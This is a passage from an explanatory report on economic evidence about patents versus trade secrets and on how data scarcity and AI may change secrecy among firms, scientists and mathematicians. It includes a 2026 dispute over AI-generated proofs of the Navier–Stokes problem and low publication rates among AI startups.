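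A method of training a language model is a process in this sense, because customers can use the finished model without seeing how the developer made it. Judging by the evidence from manufacturing, developers would keep many training methods secret even if data were plentiful.

The averages hide large differences between industries. Drugmakers said that patents protected 50% of their products and secrecy 54%. For semiconductor makers, the figures were 27% and 60%. Printers and publishers said that secrecy protected only 33% of their products and relied most on sales and service, though only twelve of their laboratories answered. Publishers have to show their products to paying customers, which is also why newspapers struggle to keep their articles from AI developers.

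### Secrecy was already increasing

Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that both their survey and the Yale survey covered, using only the larger firms in their own sample. The number of industries in which secrecy ranked first or second for products rose from none in 1983 to 24 in 1994. For processes, it rose from 12 to 31.

Some of this could be because the questionnaires used different scales and slightly different lists of methods. But a smaller government survey in 1995, which used a scale like the Yale one, also found that firms valued secrecy much more than patents for protecting products. Managers had also become more worried about disclosure. When asked about the last invention they had decided not to patent, 24% said their main reason was the information they would have to reveal.

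The increase is surprising because the United States had been strengthening patents since 1982, when it created a specialised appeals court for them. Cohen and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that tougher competition made firms value all their intellectual property more, and that firms could expand secrecy and patenting faster and more cheaply than other methods, such as lead time. A manager at a communications equipment company said that "one advantage of secrecy is it is cheap".

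So secrecy can increase a great deal within about ten years for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI companies are more secretive in 2030 than in 2020, that alone won't show that data scarcity caused the change. Secrecy also varies by country. In a parallel survey, Japanese firms reported that secrecy protected 26% of their product innovations, about half the American figure. The researchers attributed the gap to differences between the two countries' patent systems.

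### Large firms, small firms and startups

Anthony Arundel (2001) used a survey of 2,849 manufacturers that did research in seven European countries to compare how small and large firms choose between patents and secrecy. According to Hall and colleagues, more than half of the firms named lead time as their most important protection, nearly 17% named secrecy, and about 10% named patents. Firms of every size put secrecy ahead of patents, and small firms valued secrecy even more than large ones did.

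In a newer survey by the US Census Bureau, large firms were more likely than small ones to value trade secrets, but the gap was proportionally much wider for patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, analysed answers from 2008 to 2015, with a sample of more than 40,000 businesses a year. About 40% of firms with sales over $1 billion considered trade secrets important, compared with 13% of firms with sales under $10 million. For patents, the figures were 34% and 3%. A small firm was therefore over four times as likely to value trade secrets as patents, while a large firm was only slightly more likely to. Both surveys are consistent with many small firms having nothing to protect, and those that do mostly choosing secrecy.

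The Census survey covers the whole economy, including restaurants and builders, so its overall figures are low. Only 5% of firms considered ordinary patents important, and 14% considered trade secrets important. In life sciences the figures were 53% and 63%, and in information technology 15% and 38%. Only 1.4% of firms obtained any patents, but those firms did 87% of the country's private research and development (R&D), so the low share of patenting firms does not mean that nearly all American research stays unpatented. A firm that patents one invention and keeps fifty secret still counts as a patenting firm, so the survey does not show how much of these firms' research is patented.

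Mezzanotti and Simcoe also found that a firm's age made almost no difference to how much it valued any form of protection. One possible explanation they offer is that founders choose a strategy early, based on what they expect the business to become, and keep it. If so, a change in the rewards for secrecy might mainly affect new companies. But the survey doesn't follow individual firms over time, so it cannot show whether any of them changed strategy.

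*Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?* (Levine and Sichelman, 2018) uses the best evidence on startups, a 2008 University of California, Berkeley survey of 1,332 technology companies, most of them in software, biotechnology and medical devices. Biotechnology startups rated secrecy 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 4, which was not statistically different from their ratings for patents and being first to market. Software startups valued secrecy less than being first to market or copyright, but more than patents. Software is relatively easy to reverse-engineer, which limits how long a secret can last.

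Among startups that had recently chosen not to patent something, 59% of those in biotechnology said they didn't want to disclose it, compared with 25% of those in software. Roughly one company in eight answered the survey, but the respondents resembled the other companies in age, size and number of patents. Companies that the researchers later reached by telephone also gave similar answers.

Startups that earned most of their money by licensing technology valued secrecy most, followed by those that sold products and then those that sold services. This complicates the idea that data scarcity will lead firms to license instead of hoard. A company that licenses what it knows has to reveal some of it to customers, but it has more to lose if anyone else finds out.

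### Patents and secrecy together

The startups with the most patents also valued secrecy most. Those with no patents rated it 2.47 on average, while those with more than 300 gave it the maximum rating of 4. Mezzanotti and Simcoe likewise found that firms that value one kind of protection tend to value them all. Firms therefore often choose which parts of an invention to patent and which to keep secret.

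Early makers of organic chemicals patented individual compounds but kept secret how they combined them. An AI developer could similarly patent a general training technique and keep secret the settings that make it work on a large model.

Many companies also patent inventions for reasons other than stopping imitators. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 82% of the laboratories that patented products wanted to prevent rivals from patenting something related, and 59% wanted protection against lawsuits. In the 1940s the chemical company DuPont patented over 200 substitutes for nylon to protect its position in the original, though it may never have intended to sell them. An AI company's patents may likewise describe methods it doesn't use, which makes it hard for outsiders to infer its practices from them.

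### What the surveys cannot show

Hall and colleagues reviewed surveys from North America, Europe and Japan and found that they largely agree. Firms usually rank lead time and secrecy above patents. Patents are more useful for products than for processes, for large firms than for small ones, and in pharmaceuticals and chemicals than in most other industries. Differences between the surveys are harder to interpret, partly because the answers depend on who fills in the form.

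Research managers filled in many of the survey forms. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson surveyed senior in-house lawyers instead, and half said that patents were their company's most valuable intellectual property, while only 12% said trade secrets. The lawyers also didn't think that patents revealed too much. Neither group's answers are obviously more reliable, because lawyers spend their time on patents and research managers see the knowledge that never reaches the legal department.

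Firms also don't always use the protection they consider most important. In a survey of small Finnish companies, 25% said patents were their most important protection and 15% said secrecy was. Yet only 16% patented, while 62% relied on secrecy. Cost may explain part of the gap, because in other surveys small firms often say they can't afford to apply for patents or defend them in court.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Firms that patent their inventions rate patents more highly than firms that don't. They may patent because patents work for them, or they may have convinced themselves that the money they spent on patents was worth it.

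Most surveys also collect one answer per firm, although firms choose between patents and secrecy separately for each invention. Some inventions can't be patented, so a firm has little choice about whether to patent them or keep them secret. If a company has ten inventions, four of which qualify for a patent, and it patents two, it has patented 20% of its inventions but 50% of those it could have patented. The surveys mostly don't provide enough information to separate these two rates.

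It is also unclear whether firms hide their best ideas or their minor ones. James Anton and Dennis Yao argue in a theoretical paper that firms should keep large inventions secret, because patenting them gives imitators too much useful information. In a French survey, this pattern held in seven of 21 industries, while in the other fourteen, larger innovations were associated with more patenting. At the 1851 world's fair in London, patented British inventions were more likely to win prizes than unpatented ones.

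### When chemists could identify each other's ingredients

Historical records avoid some of these problems because researchers can study individual inventions and periods when outside events changed the value of secrecy. The economic historian Petra Moser collected data on over 8,000 British and American exhibits from four world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. Unlike the surveys, the fairs' catalogues list individual inventions whether or not anyone patented them. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012) reports that 89% of the British exhibits in 1851 had no patent.

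The price of a patent had little to do with whether inventors patented what they showed at London's Great Exhibition of 1851. A British patent cost about sixty times as much as an American one, yet inventors patented 11% of the British exhibits and 15% of the American ones. The industry mattered much more. Hall and colleagues report that 44% of the American manufacturing machinery was patented, but none of the American chemicals were. Competitors could copy a machine by looking at it, but at the time they had little hope of working out how to make a dye from a bottle of it.

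Later advances in chemistry, such as the periodic table, which Dmitri Mendeleev published in 1869, made it easier to work out what a substance contained. To see how inventors responded, Moser used a difference-in-differences method, which compared the change in patenting in chemicals with the change in other industries over the same period. This removed any general trend towards patenting. In an invented example, if patenting rose from 0% to 20% in chemicals and from 15% to 20% elsewhere, the method would attribute 15 percentage points to whatever was special about chemicals. Moser found a significant shift towards patents in chemicals, and *Determinants of Creativity and Innovation*, a later summary of the research, adds that other industries were unaffected.

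The chemical industry was also growing quickly and its products were changing in the same years, and either could have made patents more attractive, which weakens the comparison. The exhibits may also be unrepresentative, since inventors who depended on secrecy had a reason to avoid a public exhibition. That would make secrecy look rarer than it was. Still, the explanation fits the wider pattern, in which inventors avoided patents in industries where copying was difficult.

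Moser's earlier research also shows that inventors in countries without patents kept inventing but moved towards fields where secrecy worked. Swiss inventors concentrated on fields such as watchmaking and food processing. After the Netherlands abolished its patent law in 1869, a larger share of Dutch innovations came from food processing. Something similar could happen with datasets, which cannot be patented in many countries. If investors expect to earn money only from data that stay private, they may put less into collections that are useful only when many people can see them.

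### When the law strengthened secrecy

In the early 1980s, American states began replacing judge-made trade-secret rules with a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Because they did so in different years, the economist Ivan Png was able to compare companies in states that had adopted the law with companies in states that had not yet adopted it.

The results changed as the research developed. A 2011 working paper, which Hall and colleagues summarise, found no clear effect on patenting overall, though patenting fell in some industries where patents protect processes well. In *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png reported that companies obtained about 39% fewer patents a year after the law took effect, with smaller effects later. That would mean firms readily move from patents to secrecy when courts protect secrets better. Findings on research spending also changed, from an average fall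 of 2.4% in the working paper to a rise among larger and high-technology companies in another of Png's 2017 papers.

The main weakness is that states chose when to adopt the law. A state with a growing technology industry might have adopted it early, and its companies might have changed their patenting even without it. Png tried to correct for this using the states' record of adopting other uniform laws. Large companies also operate in many states, so it isn't always clear which state's law protects a given secret.

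### When governments controlled publication

Some inventors had no choice between patents and secrecy during the Second World War, when the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. An order halted the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) compares technologies and firms that received many orders with those that received few.

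Firms that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made it harder to turn inventions into products and led to fewer later inventions that built on them. But they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

The government picked these inventions for their military value, and demand for military technology changed sharply in 1945, so the comparison may partly reflect the end of the war rather than the effects of secrecy. Firms that choose secrecy also differ from firms forced into it, because the firms that choose it expect to profit. Secrecy should still harm other inventors to a similar degree in both cases, since they can't build on an invention they don't know about.

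A more recent change in the law had the opposite effect. Until 2000, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. A 1999 law required publication after 18 months, as Europe already did. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, whose publication dates the law did not affect. The law brought publication forward by about two years for most American patents. Later inventors cited these patents sooner and more often. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that fewer people were unknowingly inventing the same thing. Listed companies that had faced delays one standard deviation longer before the law increased their research spending by about 4%.

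Citations are an imperfect measure of learning because an applicant or examiner may cite a patent that the inventor never read. The study also covers only inventions that someone decided to patent, so it can't show how many firms chose secrecy to avoid early publication.

Some evidence suggests that most applicants could accept disclosure of their applications. The law let them keep an application confidential if they sought no protection abroad. Only 7.5% of filings between 2001 and 2005 used this option, according to research by Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde that Hall and colleagues cite. Information and communication technology had the largest share. However, giving up foreign patents was a large sacrifice for a valuable invention.

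### How much patents teach outsiders

If AI companies patented less, the public would lose whatever it now learns from patents. For some technologies this may not be much. In a survey of around 20,000 inventors in Europe, the United States and Japan, the median time they reported saving on an invention by reading patents was about six hours. The median was 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communications.

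Some American technology and biotechnology companies avoid reading patents because courts can punish knowing infringement more severely. In fast-moving fields, the information may also be out of date after 18 months. But managers of nanotechnology companies said they found patents useful, and Japanese inventors are about twice as likely as American ones to learn from them.

This weakens the argument that a retreat from AI patents would leave safety researchers much less informed. Digital communications are only a rough stand-in for AI, and the time a patent saves an engineer is a poor measure of its value to an overseer, who may want to know simply that a technique exists. But even a detailed patent rarely shows whether the company used the technique in a particular model. An auditor would need the company's internal records for that.

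### If AI makes secrets easier to crack

Moser's result suggests that firms will patent more if AI makes reverse engineering easier. In the disclosure model set out earlier, easier reverse engineering makes secrecy less attractive because secrets are more likely to get out. A developer that expects rivals to work out its training method within months might as well publish the method and claim a patent on it.

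However, the prediction assumes that patents will remain as useful as before. The periodic table helped chemists identify a rival's product but did not give them a quick way around a patent, whereas AI might do both. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, managers' most common reason for not patenting an invention was that competitors could legally invent around the patent. A capable model could search for such alternatives much faster than a team of engineers.

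In a hypothetical case, secrecy protects a method 80% of the time, a patent protects it 50% of the time, and the two cost the same, so the firm chooses secrecy. If better analysis cuts secrecy's success rate to 40% and patents work as well as before, the firm switches to a patent, as the chemists did. But if AI also makes it easier to invent around patents, so that they work only 25% of the time, the firm still chooses secrecy. It may also stop relying on either and try to stay ahead by releasing new products faster.

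Patents on training methods, like other process patents, are also hard to enforce, because a developer would have to discover that a rival had used the method inside the rival's own data centre. AI could help if it were able to infer how a model was trained from its behaviour, but this would also make training methods harder to keep secret. Patenting could therefore rise or fall, and the effect could depend on whether a method leaves traces in a model's answers.

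AI may also change the choice between patents and secrecy by producing more inventions. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) argues that the main problem AI creates for patent law is that it drastically lowers the cost of generating candidate inventions, and that the debate over whether a machine can be an inventor distracts from this problem. This is an economic argument, not a measurement of what firms have done.

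If it is right, the cost of patents will matter more. A company with ten promising ideas a year can afford to patent them all. If AI gives it 5,000 and each application costs $10,000, patenting everything would cost $50 million a year, so it would have to leave most unpatented. It could keep the rest secret, but a competitor with a similar model may find the same ideas and patent them. Publishing them would prevent this, since nobody can patent what is already public.

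Companies already publish inventions to stop others from patenting them. Hall and colleagues describe interviews with 37 large manufacturers and with patent specialists in Germany, which found that this defensive publishing was common, partly because it costs less than a patent. Some interviewees said a firm could meet the legal requirement and still keep competitors from noticing by publishing somewhere obscure or in a foreign language. AI makes this less effective, because a model can search obscure publications in many languages.

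Patent counts can't show whether firms are moving towards patents or secrecy. Many patented inventions never reach the market, according to *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. In a recent analysis of patents linked to a small-business research programme and the Department of Defense, only 21.5% showed evidence of commercial use. The number of AI patents could therefore grow while developers keep secret the methods they actually use. The Census survey would be a better guide, but the answers Mezzanotti and Simcoe analysed end in 2015, well before developers began paying large sums for training data.

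### Why datasets fit this evidence poorly

The surveys asked about product and process innovations, and a dataset is neither. De Rassenfosse, in *What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* (2025), places knowledge on a continuum from raw data to applied understanding. Patents cover only part of the applied end, and he finds that inventors patent only a small fraction of the inventions that qualify. A hospital's scans or a bank's loan records are close to the raw-data end. They can't be patented, so owners who keep them secret are not choosing secrecy over a patent.

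Training data is also harder to reverse engineer than a dye. With good enough analysis, a chemist could find out what was in a dye from a single bottle. Questioning a language model may get it to repeat some passages from its training data, but the rest of the data left only faint traces in the weights. The change that pushed chemists towards patents would therefore put little pressure on the owners of unique data, even if AI improves a great deal.

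Data owners have more to fear from people they know than from strangers. In a study of American trade-secret cases that Hall and colleagues cite, the alleged thief was an employee or business partner in 85% of federal cases and 93% of state appeals. These figures cover only disputes that reached court, and an owner is more likely to notice and sue a former employee than an unknown hacker. But they suggest that restricting access inside the company protects a dataset better than trying to outwit distant rivals. This gives companies a reason to limit what auditors can copy, but much less reason to keep auditors out.

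The same study found hardly any court cases about knowledge of what doesn't work. Records of failed experiments are among the data that AI developers would most like to have, and the law allows them to be trade secrets. But with so few cases, owners can't be sure how well a court would protect these records. It would also be difficult to prove that a competitor had avoided a mistake because of stolen records. Owners therefore have good reason to rely on locked systems and to think hard before letting a developer train on the records.

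A patent can help a company build up secret data. Google has patents on search algorithms, and people's use of those algorithms generates data about their searches, which Google uses to target advertising. Levine and Sichelman note that the legal scholars Brenda Simon and Ted Sichelman call such patents "data-generating". The patent's text is public, and the patent expires after about twenty years. The data can stay secret for longer, so a rival may be unable to match the service even once it is free to copy the algorithm. A developer that published its training methods but kept its users' conversations secret would be in a similar position.

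Some economic theory about shared knowledge does apply to data. Alfonso Gambardella and Bronwyn Hall studied communities in which everyone shares what they produce, as in open-source software. They concluded that such sharing can last for a time but is fragile, because each member could do better by using everyone else's contributions and selling their own. Members are more likely to break away as the group grows or as an individual contribution becomes more valuable. Scarcity makes some contributions more valuable, so the theory gives reason to expect that people will share less data. It also suggests a remedy, which is for leading contributors to establish a norm of sharing, for instance through a licence that requires anyone who builds on the shared work to keep it open. This can sometimes hold a group together.

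Companies have occasionally released valuable data for commercial reasons. In 1995 the drug company Merck set up a public database of gene sequences. Merck used such sequences in its research and worried that other firms would patent them and charge for access, so it was better off if everyone had them. A company could gain in the same way from making training data plentiful if it needs the data to make something else, such as medicines or computer chips, but not if the data is its main advantage.

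## Whether researchers are sharing less

Academic scientists refused some requests for their data and materials long before these could be used to train AI models. Surveys from the 2000s show their reasons, which still exist today. The strongest sign that AI is adding another reason comes from mathematics, where researchers began to worry in 2026 that an AI company would finish their work first. Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive.

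### Why scientists withheld things before AI

American universities obtained 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003, and some economists feared that these patents would stop scientists from building on one another's work. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) tested this with answers from 507 biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, government laboratories and non-profit institutes. Of these, 414 came from a random sample, and the other 93 studied one of three heavily patented proteins with good commercial prospects, a field where conflicts over access seemed especially likely.

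Patents had little effect on researchers' access to knowledge, even in the protein group. Researchers had more trouble getting materials from each other, such as cell lines and genetically modified animals. The published version of *Where excludability matters* (2007) adds that they also had trouble getting data and unpublished information. Access to materials didn't seem to depend on whether the owner had patented them. It depended more on competition between scientists, the cost of providing the material, the owner's history of commercial activity and whether the material was itself a drug.

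These causes make sense from the owner's side. A laboratory that shares its best cell line may lose the next discovery to the recipient, and growing and shipping the sample takes staff time even when the owner is happy to share. Cohen and Walsh also found that academics rarely used patents to exclude others, and could exclude them more easily by keeping their work secret or not sending the material.

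More than a third of the people in the random sample had done something commercial, such as licensing an invention or starting a company. But only 8% said commercial potential was an important reason for choosing a recent major project, while 97% cited scientific importance. Among the 37 who worked on drugs and other treatments, about 20% cited commercial potential.

Data scarcity would discourage sharing mainly through the commercial motive. If AI developers offered money for unpublished measurements, more scientists would have something to sell and a reason to refuse free requests. Even without payments, AI can strengthen the competitive motive by letting rivals make faster use of what they learn. But AI might also make data easier to share, since a model can do much of the cleaning and documentation.

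### How a restriction on gene data slowed research

Restricting data can hold back research even when anyone can view the data. From 1996, the publicly funded Human Genome Project posted each new stretch of human DNA online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and released an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could view the draft on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD, but companies had to pay substantial fees for the data and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

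The economist Heidi Williams tracked the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled for a time in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010). By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene's links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used about 3% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

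Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams checked whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera controlled for longer attracted less research. Both tests suggested that the restriction itself reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Williams also cites research on genetically engineered mice over which DuPont held rights. When the restrictions ended, citations to papers about these mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers about other mice.

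A market in data can slow research without making anything secret. Celera's restriction lasted two years at most, and everyone knew when it would end, yet its effects were still visible in 2009. The restriction ended because the public project could collect the same data again. If nobody else can collect the data, its owner could keep restrictions in place indefinitely.

Celera's entry may also have sped up the science. After the company announced its plans, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003. Celera might never have started without the prospect of selling the data, and sequencing all the genes might then have taken longer.

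### A rumour about a famous problem

OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began after its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous questions in mathematics. They set their newest model to work on all the problems that were still open.

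About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, known as the Euler problem, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and had a proof by 5 September. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, OpenAI told reporters at a news conference covered in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

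The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with him privately. After most of a year of slow progress, they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. In their version, an outside force acts on the fluid. Software had confirmed the proof by 22 August, and they were rewriting it so that other mathematicians could follow it. Buckmaster says outside pressure led them to publish before the text was ready, and he apologised for its quality. OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours later, Quanta Magazine reports.

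Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued the same day that AI has made it hard to tell which problems are difficult. As a result, he said, finding a promising problem is now the scarce and valuable part of research. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off an enormous AI effort to solve it before the original project is ready. Mathematicians may therefore do best to stop telling colleagues about promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. Tao added that AI companies make this worse by not revealing their failures or how they reached their solutions.

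OpenAI learned from the rumour only that someone might have solved the problems, not how. It is unclear how much the rumour mattered, because OpenAI says it was also responding to a sudden improvement in the new model, which it had been training since 28 August. OpenAI might have tried the same problems within weeks without the rumour.

The first effect on Buckmaster and Alpöge was also to make them publish sooner than they wanted to, which is the opposite of secrecy. Mathematicians who fear a faster rival have a reason to hide unfinished ideas but to release finished proofs immediately. Tao's warning is about unfinished ideas, which people mostly share in seminars and conversations.

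### Whether private drafts reached a rival

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the new model on those sessions and got no answer. He did not accuse the company of using them.

In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody had looked at specific users' data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also pointed out that the proofs were very different, and that its own Euler result involved no outside force.

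Three days later, OpenAI gave a more definite statement to Australia's ABC, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). It said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. theHigherGeometer asked about the earlier prompts. The two months include Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough on 15 August but not most of the preceding year of drafts. Earlier drafts would have been less useful to a rival, but they could still have shown which approach the two had chosen.

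Anthropic has faced a similar complaint. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises reporting in *Science*, describes the concerns of computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre. His group had studied a type of enzyme system for years and had shared unpublished drafts with Claude before Anthropic announced that it had identified a new system of that type. Anthropic replied it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. Neither Rodríguez Mestre nor Buckmaster claimed to have proof that a company had used their work.

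Without training on anyone's text, a provider could analyse many conversations together to learn which problems were attracting attention, where researchers were stuck and who seemed close to a result. Removing names protects people less well in a small field. If only five people in the world ask about an unusual equation, a sudden burst of questions about it can reveal a good deal about their work. There is no evidence that either company did this.

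The researchers in these disputes still use AI. Like wary companies, they can choose a stricter contract or an open model, and either would keep their drafts from the AI company but still let them share the drafts with colleagues. Distrust of AI providers therefore need not make science more closed. It would make training data scarcer, because developers would see fewer of the expert drafts they want. In that case secrecy would be causing data scarcity, whereas the usual worry is that scarcity will cause secrecy.

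### The argument over mass-produced proofs

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. The signatories see solving problems as a means to understanding, and they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They write that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to explain new ideas or credit earlier work. They also fear that AI's ideas will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to study them and pass them on. The declaration is weak evidence of growing secrecy because the signatories do not say that anyone has stopped sharing.

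Ten days later, nine researchers announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but with the company's agreement they formed an independent group instead. Members take no payment, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results.

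OpenAI released the results, which covered 372 open problems, on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice and hopes the results will lead to further progress in mathematics. It also promises to pay for workshops and conferences where people can study the proofs.

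The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes the best case that such releases add to public knowledge. He has no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do new things, some with practical value. For the same reason, he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of research. On this view, a proof that anyone can read makes research more open, whoever produced it.

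The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects the idea that the release advances mathematics. It calls posting more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship. It notes that the advisory group's first recommendation was that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the group's advice on how to present results but ignored its advice against running such tests.

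Aaronson and the association disagree more about what counts as mathematical progress than about secrecy. The October release made a great deal public, but it was also selective revealing, because OpenAI published the proofs and withheld the model that found them. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did say that it had tried about 4,000 problems, which addresses a small part of Tao's complaint about undisclosed failures.

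OpenAI also says it is working to release the model. Wider access would let mathematicians compete with the company on more equal terms and finish more of their own projects before anyone overtook them. But it would also let every other mathematician act on a rumour as OpenAI did, so it might not make people feel safer about discussing unfinished work.

### Which ideas are worth hiding

Keeping quiet protects some research much better than other research. Suppose the credit for a theorem is worth 10 units to a mathematician, and a seminar audience's comments are worth 2. If giving the seminar raises the chance of being overtaken by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.5 units, less than the comments are worth, so the mathematician should speak. If an AI company may hear of the idea and assign thousands of agents to it, the seminar might raise that chance by 50 points. The expected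 loss would then be 5 units, and silence would be better.

The mathematician gains less by staying silent if the company is likely to solve the problem anyway. When the company is already trying every well-known problem in the field, a seminar might raise the risk that it solves this one by only 10 percentage points. The expected loss from giving the seminar is then 1 unit, so the mathematician should speak after all.

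The October release suggests that many well-known problems are now in this position. OpenAI chose 4,000 problems without needing rumours. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can afford to try a problem without any sign that it is promising, although the effort on the much harder Navier–Stokes problem cost millions. Hiding an interest in a famous conjecture therefore achieves little. Mathematicians have more reason to hide new questions that aren't on any list, or an unusual approach to an old one.

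This is evidence that AI encourages secrecy, but not that data scarcity does. OpenAI did not buy the rumour or train on it, and a developer with unlimited text could beat a mathematician to a result just as easily. Mathematicians fear losing credit for their work, and competition for credit was already making biologists withhold materials in 2004.

Scarcity could give mathematicians a commercial reason to keep problems off public lists, if developers began paying well for unpublished ones. A hard problem whose solution software can check is a good training task, and willdepue's essay describes a shortage of hard tasks. The complaints so far have been about credit, attribution and understanding, not about losing the chance to sell problems.

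### What anyone has measured

Counts of papers are easy to get but provide little evidence about secrecy. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yin et al., 2025) uses more than 2 million papers that scientists posted on three preprint websites between January 2018 and June 2024 to study how language models affect scientific publishing. It doesn't examine what scientists keep back, and its data end two years before the events in mathematics. Semafor's *AI is prepared to commit science fraud, research finds* reports that arXiv, the main preprint site for mathematics and physics, has been "overwhelmed" with submissions since language models spread.

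Submissions can rise while researchers become more secretive. AI makes papers quicker to write, and fear of being overtaken makes people post finished results earlier. A mathematician might publish four papers a year instead of two but leave out the closing paragraphs on what to try next, which are the most useful part for other mathematicians planning their own work.

No published study appears to measure whether AI has led researchers to deposit fewer datasets or say less in seminars, so Tao's warning is still a well-informed prediction about incentives. Repeating the survey by Walsh and colleagues would be a good start, particularly with added questions about whether people had refused a request or withheld an idea because they feared that someone would use it with AI. Researchers could also count how often papers in a field state new open problems, or compare the share of conference talks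 about unpublished work before and after September 2026.

### What scholarly publishers allow

Academic publishers decide whether AI developers can use papers that scientists have already shared. Many open-access journals publish under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse an article, even commercially, if they give credit. These journals usually make their money by charging authors or their institutions, so they lose no sales when a developer trains on the articles. The credit requirement is hard to apply to a model, since an answer may draw on thousands of papers without reproducing any of them.

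Subscription publishers such as Wiley can sell AI developers access to their archives. These sales don't make articles more secret, because subscribers can still read them and authors can often post free versions elsewhere. But they do give publishers another reason to keep their archives behind a paywall, since developers won't pay for papers they can download freely. If data scarcity raises the price of such archives, publishers may become slower to adopt open access.

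A scientist who objects to commercial training could also choose a licence that forbids commercial use, or a journal that doesn't sell its papers to AI developers. People could still read the paper in either case. In publishing, data scarcity therefore seems more likely to affect who pays for access, and who gets the money, than whether scientists publish their findings.

### AI startups that rarely publish

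AI companies publish very little in scientific journals, with a few exceptions. In July 2026, John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues posted a study of all 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. Zhao (2026) reports in *AI's top startups are barely publishing their research* that the team looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. They found 2,077, an average of between six and seven per company, but more than half the companies had none.

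Together these companies produced only about one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025. The top 5% of them received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. Ioannidis asks how anyone can judge whether the companies' claims are valid and reproducible if they don't document their research.

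The study probably makes these companies look more secretive than they are, because it did not count the blog posts and technical reports where many of them now announce their results. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, thinks it matters more whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work. Some of the companies may also do little research worth publishing, since a startup can reach a high valuation by building a product on another developer's model.

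The totals also don't show whether the companies are publishing less than they used to. The explanations Zhao reports have little to do with data. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, says AI companies have learned that they often gain little from disclosing technical advances, whereas drugmakers can protect published discoveries with patents. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017 and patented parts of it, but Abdalla doubts that anyone pays Google to use it.

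Chinese companies in the study consistently published more than American ones. Chinese companies presumably want scarce data just as much, so the gap probably reflects business strategy. Leading Chinese developers have chosen to release their models openly. American developers had already begun to share less by early 2024. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, the top AI firms were telling employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing. The article attributes the change to the commercial race that followed the release of ChatGPT.

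## Why AI developers disclose less about training data

Leading AI developers described their training data in some detail until about 2022 and then largely stopped. They had commercial and legal reasons to withhold this information before data became scarce, and scarcity has since added another.

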